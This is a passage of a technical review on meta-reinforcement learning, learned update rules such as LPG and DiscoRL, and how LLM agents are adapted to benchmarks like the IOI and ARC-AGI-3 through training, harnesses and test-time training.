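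An agent's scores drop less on new tasks when those tasks fall between the ones it trained on. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on agents that learn from recorded data, tested simulated bodies on tasks missing from training. Scores on new running speeds, which lay at least partly within the training range, stayed fairly close to those on familiar tasks. Scores dropped more on tasks beyond the training range, such as making a four-legged body run in new directions.

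Meta-World shows a similar pattern between families. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, ran a small experiment in which MAML succeeded on 21.0% of attempts at training families and 13.2% at held-out ones. The average hides large differences:

| Held-out family | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Closing a door | 42% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 20% |
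| Opening a drawer | 4% |
| Pulling a lever | 0% |
| Placing an object on a shelf | 0% |

MAML had learned to open a door 80% of the time, and closing a door is similar. Opening a drawer and pulling a lever both involve pulling a handle along its joint, and *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) points out that none of the ten ML10 training families contains this motion. The paper's robot controller, which doesn't use meta-learning, completed both tasks in all 30 trials after training on the ML45 families, which include those tasks.

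Other kinds of adaptive agent also lose performance on unfamiliar tasks. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses demonstrations instead of rewards. Its agent succeeded 87% of the time on the ML10 training families and 57% of the time on new families after some fine-tuning. On ML45, the figures were 79% and 38%.

Meta-learning can still beat ordinary training on new tasks. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home. On two kinds of task left out of training, the meta-trained agent succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both agents did better on familiar tasks, where they averaged about 94% and 83%.

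### Does meta-learning reduce tuning?

On a new task from its training distribution, a trained RL² or AdA agent needs no hyperparameter search. It adapts over a few episodes of ordinary play, whereas a search would take dozens of training runs. According to Beck and colleagues, people instead put their effort into designing the training tasks and deciding which parts of the algorithm to learn.

The design of the training tasks largely determines what the agent can adapt to. To prepare a robot to open drawers, for example, the training must include a task that involves pulling handles. The number of tasks matters too. AdA did better with a pool of 25 billion training tasks than with 200 million, especially with a larger network. Few real problems have a simulator that can generate so many variations.

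The outer loop also has hyperparameters, and researchers still fit them to the benchmark. You and Kurniawati gave GLiBRL a simpler noise model on ML10 and a fuller one on ML45, and in a direct comparison each model did better on the benchmark they chose it for. They also used different task description sizes for locomotion and manipulation. METTA keeps most of its PPO settings fixed, but its training trials have five episodes in Meta-World and ten in the maze, and the number of parallel environments ranges from 25 to 180. With AdA, researchers must also choose the memory length, the curriculum rules and the teacher.

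Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) point out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that even the numbers of training, validation and test tasks are hyperparameters. Validation tasks are a separate set for checking progress during meta-training. ML10 and ML45 define only training and test families, so researchers who want to tune the outer loop without using the test families have to set aside some training families for validation.

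The rule for deciding when to tune also applies to meta-training, which is a longer search whose result is used on more tasks. Suppose meta-training takes as much compute as 1,000 ordinary training runs, and each new task would otherwise need a search of 20 runs. Meta-training then saves compute after 50 tasks, if the adapted agent does as well as a tuned one on all of them. Tasks outside the training distribution may still need their own searches, and each of those raises the number of tasks needed to break even.

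## Does a learned update rule work on benchmarks it was not trained on?

RL² and AdA adapt by updating their memory, so what they learn in meta-training works only with the same network, observations and actions. Other researchers use the outer loop to train the update rule, which is the procedure that turns experience into changes in an agent's network. People wrote the update rules of DQN and PPO as equations, whereas a learned update rule is a neural network. It can train a new agent from scratch on a benchmark with different observations and actions. If one such rule worked well everywhere, nobody would need to choose an algorithm for each benchmark.

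### A network that outputs learning targets

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). In every state, an agent that learns with LPG outputs its policy and a prediction vector y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. Nobody decides in advance what the vector should predict.

One update has four steps:

1. The agent acts for 20 time steps.
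2. For each time step, the LPG network receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and the prediction vectors for the current and next states. It works backwards from the last time step, so its output for one step can depend on what happened later.
3. For each time step, it outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ.
4. The agent changes its weights in the direction of

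π̂ × (gradient of log π(a|s)) − α_y × (gradient of KL(y ‖ ŷ))

A positive π̂ makes the chosen action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The other term moves the prediction toward its target, with weight α_y. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, π̂ would be the advantage and the prediction would be the state's value. LPG has to learn substitutes for both. The LPG network never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents for a maze or an Atari game.

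### Training the rule through the agents' updates

The outer loop adjusts every weight of the rule, in the same way that some meta-gradient methods adjust a learning rate. Suppose a bandit has two arms, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and the rule has a single weight η, with π̂ = η × reward. The agent has one weight θ and chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 it picks each arm half the time. If it pulls A, the gradient of log π is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 1, θ becomes 0.5η.

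| η | Probability of choosing A after the update |
|---|---|
| −1 | 38% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |

At η = 0, the return after the update rises by 0.125 for each unit of η, so the outer loop increases η. The resulting rule makes rewarded actions more likely, although nobody programmed it to.

LPG's training ran 960 agents in parallel, each in its own environment. After every five updates, it measured each agent's return and differentiated back through those updates to find how each weight of the rule had affected that return. Five updates are a tiny part of an agent's training, so the gradient captures little of any benefit that comes much later.

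Oh and colleagues found that fixed learning rates made this process unstable, because an update that is too large in one environment may be too small in another. They therefore used a bandit algorithm to choose the learning rate and α_y separately for each training environment, so even the search for a general rule relied on automatic per-environment tuning.

### From toy tasks to Atari

The rule was trained on 15 toy environments. Ten were small grids in which the agent collects objects with positive or negative rewards. The other five were chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end of the episode, sometimes with misleading random rewards in between.

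LPG beat A2C on most of these environments. A version that used an ordinary value function and learned only how to update the policy did much worse, so learning what to predict was important. To find out what the predictions contained, Oh and colleagues trained a small network to recover the true state values from y. It did this almost as well from y as from an ordinary value function, and it also recovered values for lower discount factors, which a single number can't capture.

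Oh and colleagues then used the rule, LPG, to train agents on 57 Atari games, and the agents outperformed humans on 14. LPG was still behind A2C overall but did better on a few games, such as Tutankham. The test did involve some tuning on Atari. They used Breakout and Boxing to choose the learning rate, α_y and the best version of the rule, and they added a baseline term to the update because it helped slightly on Atari.

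Adding toy environments, especially the chains, quickly raised the number of games with superhuman scores. That left open whether the number of training tasks or their content mattered more. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separated the two by training LPG on random grid levels and testing it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Performance rose with the number of levels, but five levels that people had designed to include delayed and random rewards gave better results than 64 random ones.

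The GROOVE method finds useful training levels automatically. It trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C on the same level, then trains more often on the levels where A2C outscores the learned rule by the most. This worked better than comparing the learned rule with a perfect policy, probably because a perfect policy also scores much higher on levels that no algorithm could learn in the time available. After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had a higher mean score than LPG on 39 Atari games and a lower one on 17. Both remained below the best hand-designed algorithms.

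### DiscoRL

Oh et al. (2025) scaled up the approach at Google DeepMind and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. A DiscoRL agent makes predictions about each action as well as each state. Some predictions have no assigned meaning, as in LPG, while others have a fixed role, such as estimating an action's value. The rule outputs a target for the whole policy instead of a single number for the chosen action, and the agent moves its policy and predictions toward their targets.

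The team trained two versions of the rule. Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games. Disco103 learned from the same games plus the 16 ProcGen games and the 30 tasks of DMLab. *Nature*'s results, as summarised in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), were:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained in parallel | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
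| Atari | IQM of 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods | Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | Competitive | Human level |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero |

Disco57 came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition on NetHack, a complex dungeon game, without the hand-made subtasks that specialised entries can use. On Atari, it beat earlier agents with hand-designed rules, including strong ones that use a world model, and took less wall-clock time than MuZero.

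The Atari score is weak evidence of how Disco57 would do on unfamiliar benchmarks, because it trained on the same 57 games. The score is closer to the result of a very thorough cross-environment search. Disco57's ProcGen score and both rules' results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are better evidence, because in each case the rule had not trained on that environment. These environments are all games with discrete actions, though, so the results don't show whether the rules would work on a robot.

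The predictions also contained more than ordinary values. They often spiked before large rewards and carried information about how random the policy would be in the future. When the researchers altered the predictions for future states, the current targets changed, so the learned rule uses its own form of the bootstrapping in DQN.

People still designed the agent's outputs, the form of the loss and the training procedure.

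### What meta-training costs

| Rule | Training environments | Computation | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 15 toy tasks | 16 TPUv2 cores for 24 hours | About 10 billion |
| GROOVE | Grid levels | 1 GPU for 3 hours | – |
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | About 34 billion |
| Disco103 | 103 games and tasks | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours | – |
| GREMLIN | 16 random neural games | 616 GPU-hours | 0.22 billion |

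Disco103 took about 123,000 core-hours, or 51 days on 100 such cores. LPG took 384 core-hours on older chips, though Disco57 used only about three times as many steps as LPG. Most of the extra compute therefore comes from larger networks and more complex games, not from more experience.

Meta-training produced the best version of Disco57 after roughly 600 million steps per game, as much play as three full Atari experiments. An ordinary search that ran a dozen configurations at full length on all 57 games would need four times as much experience. Each meta-training step takes more computation, however, because it has to differentiate through the agents' updates.

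Google DeepMind has released Disco103's weights, so other researchers can use the rule without training it themselves. Few groups could afford to train a new rule for each kind of task.

### Training a rule on random games

Human-designed games are in limited supply, so Gaspard (2026) tried to train an update rule on games made from random neural networks in *GREMLIN*. The state is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network turns the state and one of four actions into the next state. A second random network assigns a preferred action to every state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it takes a different one. A third scores each new state, and this score makes up the rest of the reward. Every episode lasts 128 steps.

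Many random games aren't worth learning, so Gaspard trained a variant of DQN twice on each candidate. A game was kept only if both agents clearly beat the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions. Sixteen of the games that passed became the training set. Gaspard trained the update rule with DiscoRL's procedure, starting from random weights, and then used the finished rule to train new agents for 4 million steps per game.

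GREMLIN did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 test games. On three groups of its own training games, it closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN. On four new games from the same generator, it closed 96% of the gap and beat DQN on one. The human-designed tasks were harder. The table gives average returns over five agents, where higher is better.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
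|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN scored lower than DQN on all six games it was not trained on. It closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, far less than on its training games. Its results were also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, but the other two scored 19 and 34.

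Disco103 beat DQN only on Qbert and Seaquest, and its lead on Seaquest was smaller than the spread between agents. Its training set included all four Atari games, but the agents here received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images and used small networks with two layers of 64 units. They made 4 million decisions per game, whereas DiscoRL's evaluation gave each agent 200 million environment steps. All agents with a learned rule used the same learning rate of 0.01. On Breakout, Disco103 barely improved on the untrained rule.

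GREMLIN also had a higher average score than Disco103 on nine of its 16 training games. Earlier, LPG beat A2C on its training tasks, so even a learned rule that takes little compute to train can do well on tasks like those it was trained on.

### When the test conditions change the winner

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103 on small control problems, mostly versions of the paddle game Catch. Disco103 worked on Catch with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. It has a memory that persists from one update to the next, and when Luo reset this memory after every update, the rule failed with rewards smaller than normal. The rule has therefore learned to handle some of the scaling that DreamerV3's designers built in by hand.

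The learning rate affected speed more than the final result. On a larger version of Catch, agents reached a final score of 0.974 after about 133,000 steps with a rate of 0.01. With a rate of 0.0003, they reached 0.995 but took about 500,000 steps.

How Disco103 compared with other algorithms depended heavily on the setup. In one test, the left and right actions swapped partway through training, and Disco103 recovered much better than DQN with its usual store of past experience. When Luo gave both algorithms stores of the same size, DQN was slightly ahead. Its lead grew when Luo also cleared the store at the moment of the swap. Disco103 had seemed more adaptable largely because DQN was replaying so much outdated experience.

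Results on tasks without episodes were also mixed. On a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but on a tracking task DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73. In an exploration test where the agent must find a single distant reward, Disco103, A2C and DQN reliably solved problems up to the same depth.

### Disco103 with other learning agents

Disco103 was trained in environments with one learning agent. In cooperative tasks, the problem keeps changing for each agent because its partners are also learning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, in more than 1,800 runs.

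Disco103 did worse than MAPPO in all 24 paired comparisons on three simple tasks with moving particles. In a navigation task where the agents must reach their goals together, Disco103 was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps. After about 1 million steps, its return was slightly higher (1.83 compared with 1.74), but its agents completed the task only 68% of the time, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Disco103's agents had learned to get close to the goals, which earns reward, without always reaching them together.

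In Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen, Luo and Li tested each trained agent with its own teammate and with ten unfamiliar partners.

| | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| With its own teammate, after training | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| With unfamiliar partners, before training | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| With unfamiliar partners, after training | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO learned rigid routines that suit only its own teammate, while Disco103 stayed flexible. MAPPO's agents did collide with or block their partners more often, 28% of the time compared with 13% for Disco103. But training lowered both algorithms' scores with unfamiliar partners. Some of those partners can make soup by themselves, so even an untrained agent scores well with them if it stays out of the way. Disco103 learned little about cooking (it scored 2.8), so its agents may have done better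 with unfamiliar partners mainly because their behaviour had changed less.

Luo and Li also checked whether bad settings were limiting Disco103's performance. They tried nine combinations of the learning rate and the bonus for random behaviour on two tasks, then tested the best ones on new seeds. Tuning gave Disco103 no measurable gain on either task, whereas MAPPO improved clearly on one and possibly on the other. Disco103 may need less tuning than MAPPO, at least for these two settings, but tuning also can't fix its performance on tasks that don't suit it.

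### Different ways to learn an algorithm

Differentiating through updates is only one way to produce a learned algorithm. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several approaches:

- **Black-box learning** trains a neural network to replace part of the algorithm, using meta-gradients or an evolutionary search.
- **Distillation** trains a new network of the same or half the width to copy the first one's outputs. Symbolic distillation looks for a formula instead.
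- **Language-model proposals** start from a known algorithm. A model, here OpenAI's o3-mini, suggests changes to the code and sees how each one performs.

Most of the algorithms were trained on one simulated robot or four MinAtar games and tested on other tasks, including other robots and a version of Crafter.

| What the methods had to learn | Best on training tasks | Best on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
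| PPO's penalty for large policy changes | Black-box learning and its copies | Language model |
| A simple optimiser | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN, an optimiser with many inputs | Black-box learning and its same-size copy | Same-size copy, by a little |
| OPEN with a memory | Black-box learning | Language model |
| LPG | – | Distilled copies, by an uncertain margin |

The language model usually did best on new tasks because its algorithms stayed close to the PPO or Adam code it began with. Its optimisers also benefited from a learning rate that the researchers had tuned separately for each test environment. The approach failed badly on the version of OPEN without a memory, where the model couldn't make good use of the many inputs, and it couldn't be applied to LPG, which has no well-known algorithm to start from.

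Black-box learning handled complicated inputs best but needed the most environment steps. Distillation needed no extra steps because it trains a copy of the learned rule on artificial inputs. Copies of the same size as the original sometimes transferred better. Symbolic distillation seldom helped and failed when there were many inputs. Goldie and colleagues trained each algorithm only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

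### Generating tasks for algorithm discovery

Language models that design algorithms can also overfit if they always work on the same few problems. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which can generate about 99 billion tasks. Each task specifies which parts of the code the model may rewrite, which datasets or environments it may experiment on, and which hidden ones will be used to test the result. For example, the model might write a loss function and a network while experimenting on the robot Ant and the game Freeway, and its algorithm would then be tested on a robot that pushes objects and on Craftax.

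The tasks are less varied than one might expect from the total. Each environment can be used for training, testing or neither, so just 13 environments can be divided in more than 1.5 million ways. One of the 14 fields, reinforcement learning with several agents, contains 98% of the tasks.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2025 on a fixed selection of these tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code 66% of the time. In Elo scores, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, it was 98 points behind the standard algorithms on the environments it could experiment on and 146 points behind on the hidden ones. The larger deficit on hidden environments suggests overfitting, which would not have shown up without hidden tests. Stronger models are now available, so the gap to standard algorithms may have closed.

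They also had another language model improve DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions over 30 rounds, using a total of 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. On hidden environments in fields not used in the tuning, the Elo scores were 983, 994, 1,000 and 1,024, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap, but the steady rise fits the LPG and GROOVE results, in which a wider range of training tasks led to better transfer.

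### Breadth, computation or test conditions?

GROOVE provides the clearest evidence that the choice of training tasks matters, because it uses the same kind of rule as LPG and mainly changes which levels the rule trains on. The comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 also supports training on more environments. Disco103 did better on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither rule had trained on. However, it also used almost twice as much computation, mostly because it was trained with more agents (about 600 core-hours per agent, compared with 512 for Disco57). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more environments from that of more computation.

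Training on many tasks isn't enough if they all pose the same problem. GREMLIN almost matched DQN on new games from its own generator, so it had trained long enough to handle that family of games. Its weaker results on human-designed tasks suggest that the family was too narrow. In GREMLIN's games, the agent gets useful feedback at every step, while in Acrobot it has to build up momentum for a long time to reach the goal. More computation might still have helped, since Gaspard trained only one rule and GREMLIN used about 150 times fewer steps than Disco57.

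Disco103 does well in one study and badly in another with the same weights, so the breadth of its training and the computation used to train it can't explain the difference. It trained on Breakout and belongs to a family of rules with record Atari scores, yet it learned almost nothing on Breakout in Gaspard's test. The agent's network, inputs, learning rate or length of training must have made the difference. The setup also mattered in the comparison with DQN on Catch, where the size of the replay buffer determined which did better.

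Disco103 is a strong candidate for a game with images and discrete actions, given a large network and a long training run. Otherwise, a user should compare it with a tuned DQN or PPO before relying on it. It would be useful to run Disco103 and DQN on Gaspard's six tasks with several network sizes and learning rates, giving both the same tuning budget. That would show how much of Disco103's poor performance comes from the rule and how much from the network size and learning rate.

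## Do agents built on large language models still need per-benchmark adaptation?

Developers first train a large language model on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and give rewards. The model can then attempt a new game or contest problem immediately. It usually keeps its weights fixed and adapts through the text that accumulates in its input, much as RL² adapts through its memory.

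Developers of agents built on large language models don't have to pick a learning rate or a discount factor for each new benchmark. But they can still fit an agent to a benchmark by choosing training tasks that resemble it, writing strategies into the prompt, or changing the harness, the software that feeds the model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

### Programming contests with and without a hand-built strategy

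The clearest comparison is in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025). It uses the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for school students. Each problem has several separately scored subtasks, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs for each problem.

OpenAI's general model at the time was o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For the contest, the company trained o1 further on hard programming problems to make o1-ioi, and its engineers designed a strategy for choosing what to submit:

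1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Ask the model to write 256 random test inputs per subtask, and group the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Score each group with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit the top program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask.

The engineers chose the sizes of the penalties by random search on problems from earlier olympiads, which is ordinary tuning to a benchmark.

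The later model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and used no strategy of this kind. For each problem, it received the whole problem in a single prompt and produced 1,024 solutions, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points out of 600.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
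|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-built strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation | 396 |

The hand-built strategy added 57 points. The score with 10,000 submissions shows that o1-ioi had written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the strategy failed to select them within 50 submissions. For some problems, o3 wrote a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs, so it had learned to do some of the checking that o1-ioi relied on the engineers' test inputs for.

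On CodeForces, a contest website that rates its users, the strategy raised o1's rating more than the specialised training did. The training raised it from 1,673 to 1,807, and the full strategy then raised it to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724 without the strategy.

OpenAI did not run o3 with the o1-ioi strategy, so it is unclear whether the strategy would still have helped. The experiment also can't separate the effect of learning to reason from that of more training and newer data, since the version of o3 tested on the IOI had both of those advantages. It does show that a stronger model can overtake a weaker one that has specialised help, as Sutton's Bitter Lesson predicts.

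Teams with weaker models still use such strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, also generate many programs, group them by behaviour and rank the groups. With this method, gpt-oss-120b became the first model with downloadable weights to reach a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad. The pipeline in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also adapts the training, combining selected contest problems, artificial training data, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of each answer.

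### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has up to five keys, an undo button and a click, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the foundation made harder and deliberately different from the public games. Official scores for leading models come from 55 of the private games.

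The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs:

level score = (human baseline's actions / agent's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by testers who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions earns 25%, and one that takes fewer earns only a little extra. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game makes up a third of the score.

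Very different results can therefore give similar scores. An agent that finishes all five levels with 20% more actions than the baseline scores 69%. One that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last scores 67%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### A harness that solved one game and failed another

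The foundation wanted the official score to measure how well a model copes with something new, not how much work people had put into preparing it. The foundation distinguishes two kinds of preparation. In task-specific overfitting, the designer has already seen the games the agent will play. An extreme case is a harness that replays recorded human moves, and the foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game. In domain-specific overfitting, the designer hasn't seen the test games but trains the model on many imitations of them or gives the harness strategies for this type of game.

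To see how well a harness carries over to new games, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games. It then ran these harnesses on all the public games, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. The results with Claude Opus 4.6 on two of the games were:

| Game | No harness | Harness from researchers at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
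| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The foundation concludes that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. Its example is slightly more favourable to harnesses, because the harness helped on TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on, though it was no use on another new game. The foundation chose these two games to show the extremes, so we can't infer the average gain from them. They do show that a model can have the ability to solve a game and still score zero without the right software around it.

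For its official leaderboard, the foundation chose a minimal harness, with the same short prompt for every model and no tools. The prompt says only that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how its replies will be used.

### Standard and adapted set-ups

Even a minimal harness involves choices, and they can suit some models better than others. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

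OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize replied that it leaves out settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder. It has since decided to report both kinds of result. Its "provider adapter" lets a model use the memory features that its own developer built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of that model, released in September 2026, at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

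| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, choosing the wrong effort setting could lower the score by 45 points. With the adapter, the choice hardly mattered, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

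The gap between the two set-ups persists in newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists its best score as 97.7%. Which model comes first therefore depends on the set-up, just as whether a new algorithm beat TRPO once depended on the choice of public code.

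The adapter contains no information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same two features in its own products. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. The adapter is closer to a good default configuration for one family of models than to tuning for one benchmark. But OpenAI recommended these settings to others after investigating a low score on this benchmark, so the benchmark influenced which settings people now use to compare models.

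Changes in the model explain more of the progress than changes in the set-up. On the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. The adapter added another 37 points, bringing the score to 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the company for relying on the 99.9% figure. Comparing it with the older model's 7.8% would also credit the new model with the adapter's effect.

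Neither set-up shows how much a developer adapted the model during training. The foundation suspects that developers adapted models to the earlier benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether on purpose or not. Those tasks represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. The private ARC-AGI-3 games make such adaptation harder, but outsiders can't rule out that developers trained leading models on many games of the same general kind.

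### Agents that write their own tools

A model that can run code can do some of the adaptation itself. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. It later added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Astra made these tools while playing, and they fit the game as closely as anything a human designer would have built.

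This approach also works with smaller models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests its ideas about a game by taking a few actions at a time. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and does not train on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card.

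Frieder's team did not have to write rules for individual games, but it did a lot of other work for the competition. The team compressed the model to fit the permitted hardware, changed the software that runs it, and used weights from further reinforcement learning for the last hours of the ARC-AGI-3 run. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of many such choices.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether a model can build a harness that works on new games. Each model wrote a complete harness, played five development games with it and revised the code twice. Across 27 attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Scores improved more on the development games than on held-out games, and some revisions that made the agent cheaper to run also lowered its score. Similarly, one of Bellemare and colleagues' Atari agents did worse on unseen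 games.

Other researchers tune the harness's code to each environment, much as one would tune hyperparameters, and don't aim for a harness that transfers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) revises the harness separately for each ARC-AGI-3 game and compares the best scores found along the way. These scores measure how well an agent can do on a game after repeated attempts, whereas the official leaderboard measures how efficiently an agent learns the game the first time.

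### Training on one problem at a time

Some systems adapt their weights to each test problem. The breakthrough method in the 2024 ARC Prize competition was test-time training, in which the model trains briefly on material made from each puzzle before attempting it. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, takes this much further. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A neural network suggests the next steps of a proof, and a search like AlphaZero's explores them. AlphaProof first learns by reinforcement learning on tens of millions of problems. If it then fails to solve a hard problem, it continues training on that problem alone:

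1. A language model writes a large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases, simpler versions and related statements.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants. Lean checks the proofs, and the network learns from the successful ones.
3. AlphaProof keeps returning to the original problem with the improved network, until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

One problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for every real number α for which the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers. An easier variant might ask only for a proof that even integers work, and another might assume that α is an integer. A network that has learned to prove these variants has been trained on many of the steps it needs for the full problem.

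AlphaProof solved three of that olympiad's five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored enough points for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean. The system then took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

This is a very strong form of per-task adaptation, since the network's weights end up specialised for one problem. But no researcher has to study the problem or choose settings for it, and the same procedure runs on every problem. The drawback is the computation, most of which, unlike in meta-training, must be repeated for each new problem.

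The olympiad result doesn't show how much of the success came from learning on the variants and how much from days of computation on one problem. A search of the same length with fixed weights would be the right comparison. The method also depends on a reliable check of every answer and an easy way to generate related problems, both of which mathematics provides. A robot in a new building has neither, unless somebody has made a good simulator of the building.
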